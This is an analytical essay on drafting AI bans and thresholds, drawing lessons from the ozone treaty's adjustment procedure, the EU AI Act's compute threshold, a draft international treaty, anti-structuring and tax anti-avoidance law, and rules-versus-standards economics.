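The ozone treaty has a fast procedure, called adjustment, for chemicals already on its list and a slow one for adding new chemicals. Article 2(9) lets the parties change a listed chemical's ozone-depleting potential or tighten the limits on producing and consuming it (reprinted in Attorney General's Chambers, *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia*, 2023). They must have at least six months' notice of a proposal and must try to reach consensus before voting.

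An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. This is unusual, because treaty obligations normally bind only the countries that have ratified them. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice, according to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an entry in the University of Oregon's treaty database.

The voting rule partly protects governments that might be outvoted. In 1987 an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all consumption of the listed chemicals, so a few big consumers could block it. A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP (the UN's environment programme), replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of the rest. Roughly 50 of the 198 parties are in the second group, so about 26 industrialised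 countries could block a proposal that every other party supported. So far the parties have always decided by consensus instead of voting.

Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At four meetings the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment together, so the delays can be compared directly.

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect after | Amendment took effect after |
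|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 8 months | 27 months |

(The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties.)

These delays don't include the negotiations, which took seven years for the Kigali Amendment, or the extra time for countries that ratify late. UNEP's *Amendments* lists only five amendments in the treaty's history, with none between 1999 and 2016.

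Adjustment works well when the parties have listed the right chemical but set too loose a limit. In September 2007 they moved the developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs from 2040 to 2030, and the change took effect the following May. The cost fell on companies that had built factories expecting ten more years of sales. But adjustment does not prevent substitution, the main way round a list. For example, it can't restrict dichloromethane until an amendment adds that chemical to the list.

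The Kigali Amendment slightly widened the fast procedure by letting the parties adjust global warming potentials too, according to the text published by the Government of Canada. The parties could therefore replace the treaty's value for HFC-143a with NOAA's higher one.

### Moving the European threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have improved. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

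The European Commission can also designate an individual model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, according to *Article 52* in its online guide to the Act. The criteria include the model's size, test results and number of users. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

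In principle, these two powers cover most of the ways round a compute threshold. The Commission could designate DeepSeek's R1, for example, even though its training compute was below the threshold. It could also designate a small model distilled from a large one, or a model that reaches dangerous abilities because training methods have improved.

The Commission has been slow to use its powers to change the threshold and to designate models below it. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the Commission would brief member states on plans to update the threshold. The following February, an internal document listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act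 implementation* (2026) that the same document had "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating models. In April, he noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were about to pass it. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have changed the threshold or designated any model below it.

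Most of the pressure on the Commission has also been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to spare their own companies. A respectable argument for raising it is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those models improve, fewer of the older ones deserve attention.

A ban on dangerous capabilities would need to lower its compute threshold as training gets more efficient. The same evidence of progress supports raising the threshold in a law aimed at the most advanced models. If a ban merely told officials to keep up with the state of the art, they could raise or lower the threshold. It would be safer to let them lower it quickly but require a new statute to raise it.

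Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose reviewing the threshold regularly with help from expert groups. Fixed review dates would make decisions harder to put off, but they wouldn't provide the staff to make good ones. The EU's AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

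The EU AI Office has had the power to demand documents and run its own tests since August 2026. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still partly set the definitions the office has to enforce, including what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and calls for a public system for recording those choices. Such records would especially help officials who want to designate a model below the threshold, since they will mostly rely on tests its developer designed.

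### Emergency changes in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow much faster changes than the ozone treaty does. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of its technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the size at which owners must declare a chip cluster, or the boundaries of banned research. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it.

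The council would initially have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could therefore end an emergency limit after a month by doing nothing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text, has a council of 15 instead. If the members couldn't reach a consensus within 24 hours, they would decide by majority vote. With the minimum attendance of ten, six votes would be enough to keep a new limit in force. Limits would be harder to block under this version, but the two countries with the most advanced AI could be outvoted, and they might not sign a treaty on those terms.

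An immediate change could also outlaw a training run that was legal when it started. Adjustments to the ozone treaty have given companies at least eight months to prepare. Scher and colleagues accept the harsher approach of immediate changes because they think a single mistake could be fatal. For less extreme dangers, letting existing runs finish under supervision would probably be fairer.

### Compute and capability together

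Compute thresholds miss efficient models and capability tests are expensive, so a ban could use both. Its effect would then depend largely on whether it covers models that meet either condition or only those that meet both.

The table applies a hypothetical law to four models, using a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a test of whether a model is at least as capable as DeepSeek-V3. It also shows the results under the European arrangement, with the capability test as the measure of systemic risk.

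| Model | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Passes the test? | Both required | Either sufficient | European arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| GPT-4 | Yes | No | Not caught | Caught | Caught, unless OpenAI proves it harmless |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | Not caught | Caught | Caught only if the Commission designates it |
| GPT-3 | No | No | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

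If a law covers only products that meet two criteria, a developer can escape it by avoiding either one. American chip rules had this weakness in 2022, when Nvidia slowed a chip's links to other chips without reducing its computing speed. Heim and Koessler recommend roughly a compute filter followed by a capability test for choosing which models to regulate, but this would exempt R1 at the first step, before anybody tested it.

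If either condition is enough, the ban covers R1, but it also covers GPT-4, an older and weaker model. Somebody would also have to test every small model, and even a very good test makes mistakes. Suppose developers release 10,000 models, ten of which have the banned ability, and the test finds all ten but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag about 110 models, 100 of them harmless. A compute filter might cut the number of models to 200 and keep eight of the dangerous ones. The test would then wrongly flag only about two models, but it would miss the two dangerous ones that the filter removed.

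That drawback might be acceptable in a law that determines which companies must write safety reports, but it is harder to accept in a ban. Drafters could lower the filter to, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, which would catch R1 but require more testing.

California's legislators moved in the opposite direction with SB 1047. An early draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and models that could be expected to perform about as well. After developers complained, the legislators dropped the second part and added a requirement that training had cost more than $100 million. The early draft would have covered a model that matched the leading ones with less compute than the threshold, but the version the governor vetoed would not.

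The capability half of a combined test is also still experimental. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes giving each model a range of existing tests and using statistics to reduce the results to one or a few general scores. Regulators could then compare models without arguing over every test, but a general score could hide a single dangerous skill.

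### Punishing attempts to circumvent

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies on deterrence. It would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its bans and pauses. Individuals would face prison, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

It is hard to tell circumvention from compliance, because developers who obey a ban are also trying to avoid it. If a developer stops its model one domain short of the limit, a court has to decide what the ban was for. The developer has complied if Sanders and Casar want to stop AI from matching people in every domain, but it has circumvented the ban if they want to prevent a takeover and the model has already mastered everything useful for one. Their definition of superintelligence covers both aims, so it doesn't settle which one the court should use.

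A narrower clause can ban a specific method of evasion. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split up a transaction to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under the limit. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that splitting was illegal. Within months, Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge.

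Making the crime easier to prove led the tax authorities to seize the bank accounts of shopkeepers and restaurant owners whose only suspicious act was to make frequent deposits just below $10,000. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of 278 such cases and found that the money had come from a legal source in 91 percent of them. Congress restricted the seizures in 2019.

AI bans could include clauses of this kind against splitting. The treaty draft with the 15-member council already forbids governments to break up chip clusters, or move chips between sites, to escape monitoring. A similar clause could forbid a company to divide a training run into smaller ones to stay below a limit, or to move research to smaller models to escape SB 27. But researchers do thousands of small runs for ordinary reasons. Prosecutors will need internal emails if the law requires proof of motive,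 and without that requirement the law will catch plenty of harmless work.

### What tax law does about avoidance

Tax authorities have the longest experience with general clauses. Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. In its original form, the rule let the government cancel a tax benefit if the taxpayer had arranged a transaction mainly to get that benefit and the result abused the provisions the taxpayer relied on. To apply the second condition, a court must work out what those provisions were meant to achieve. The Sanders and Casar summary does not include this step.

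The Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule to Deans Knight in 2023. Deans Knight had been a struggling drug company with about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law lets a company subtract old losses from later profits, but restricts this once somebody else takes control, which normally means owning enough shares to elect most of the board. In 2008 an investor agreed to take 79 percent of the company's equity but only 35 percent of the votes, and used a contract to get most of the power that control would have given it. The company then went into a new business and subtracted the old losses from its profits.

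Nobody had acquired control of the company as the law defined it, but the Court ruled against the company seven to one because Parliament had wanted to stop outsiders from buying companies for their tax losses. The dissenting judge thought the majority had replaced a clear test with a vague one. She argued that Parliament had chosen the narrow definition of control deliberately and that businesses had relied on it.

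By then the government had won four of the six Supreme Court cases under the rule. Britain adopted a narrower rule in 2013, aimed only at arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and an independent panel that reviews such arrangements has sided with the tax authority in nearly all its published opinions. These results show that general clauses can work in court, but not how much avoidance they prevent, because officials choose which cases to bring and nobody can count the schemes that advisers decided not to sell.

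The Canadian case also took about 15 years from the agreement to the final judgment. That delay is tolerable in tax, where the government can still collect the money with interest. A developer that got round an AI ban could train several generations of models in that time and publish the weights. A general clause in an AI ban would therefore need a way to intervene early, such as a court that can halt training within days or a requirement that an agency approve doubtful projects before they start.

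### A purpose test for AI

A ban could also depend on what a developer is trying to build, just as the general purpose criterion makes a chemical's legality depend on its intended use. The MIRI draft partly does this by having countries promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it.

Broad wording helps stop developers from getting round a ban by switching to a substitute. Scher and colleagues point out that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent a different kind of AI outside the definition. But broad wording can also cover too much, and they concede that their own definition of AI may be too broad because it could include spellcheckers.

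Chemical inspectors can ask whether a factory's stock fits its stated purpose. An inspector of AI companies could likewise question a company that claims to be predicting the shapes of proteins but has bought enough chips for 10²⁶ FLOP and is training on the text of the internet. This test fails for general-purpose models, because their stated purpose is to be good at everything. Many companies now say they want to build AI that surpasses people. Under a purpose test they would presumably stop saying so, and inspectors would learn less about their plans.

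The draft partly avoids the need to prove intent by presuming that anyone who trains AI above its limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. But the presumption applies only after a developer has broken a limit. If a developer stays below every limit, perhaps by splitting up the work, a government would still have to prove their purpose.

### Fair warning

The American constitution doesn't let the government imprison people under a law too vague for them to understand. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous that version was. The Court had already tried in four earlier cases to give the phrase a settled meaning.

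A developer charged with building a system that "can easily be modified" to match people "across a broad range of domains" could make a similar complaint. The judge would have to imagine the modification and decide how easy it would be. As in *McFadden*, the drug analogue case, requiring proof that the defendant knew the relevant facts would weaken the complaint but might not defeat it.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's rule that shops needed a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court reasoned that a company can study the rules beforehand and ask officials what they mean, and that the penalties were only civil. This suggests putting the broad language of an AI ban into licence conditions, enforced with fines and orders to stop, and reserving prison for people who cross a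 precise line or ignore an order. The drawback is that this gives more power to the officials who decide what the licence means.

### When is a precise rule cheaper?

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the usual economic account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, legislators decide what is allowed before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty not to drive at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards.

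Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to study the problem in advance. Standards cost more to use, because every court, and every company that asks a lawyer for advice, has to do part of that study again. A rule is therefore cheaper if people will use it often enough:

number of uses > (extra cost of writing the rule) ÷ (saving per use)

Suppose it costs $9 million more to write a precise AI rule than a general standard, and the rule saves $90,000 in legal work each time someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 100 uses. Developers fine-tune tens of thousands of models, so a rule makes sense there. But if they start only 40 very large training runs a year and the rule is out of date after two years, it gets 80 uses before somebody has to rewrite it, and the standard is cheaper. (These costs are invented. Real ones would be hard to estimate.)

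Kaplow also argued that a rule works better than a standard if it lets people find out more easily what the law requires, because people can't adjust their behavior to a standard if they don't know its content. That matters less for a handful of rich companies with large legal departments than for motorists. He also warned against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard and then blaming rules in general for the difference, since legislators can write complicated rules too.

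The calculation leaves out circumvention, which strengthens the case for standards. A developer reads the rule after legislators have finished it, often knows the technology better than they did, and can stop just short of the limit. Under a standard, it can't be sure where the limit is, so a cautious company will stay further from it. Schemes like the Deans Knight contract are also rare and all different, and in such cases Kaplow's argument favours deciding afterwards what the law forbids.

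Even a numerical threshold is somewhat vague. The two usual ways of estimating training compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one method could be over the European threshold by the other. But this leaves much less room for dispute than the meaning of "superintelligence" does.

Precision matters most between governments that distrust each other. If American officials accused a Chinese laboratory of exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors could in principle check the records of its chips. They could not use records in the same way to prove that the laboratory's research "materially advances" towards superintelligence, and China would have as much trouble proving this about an American laboratory.
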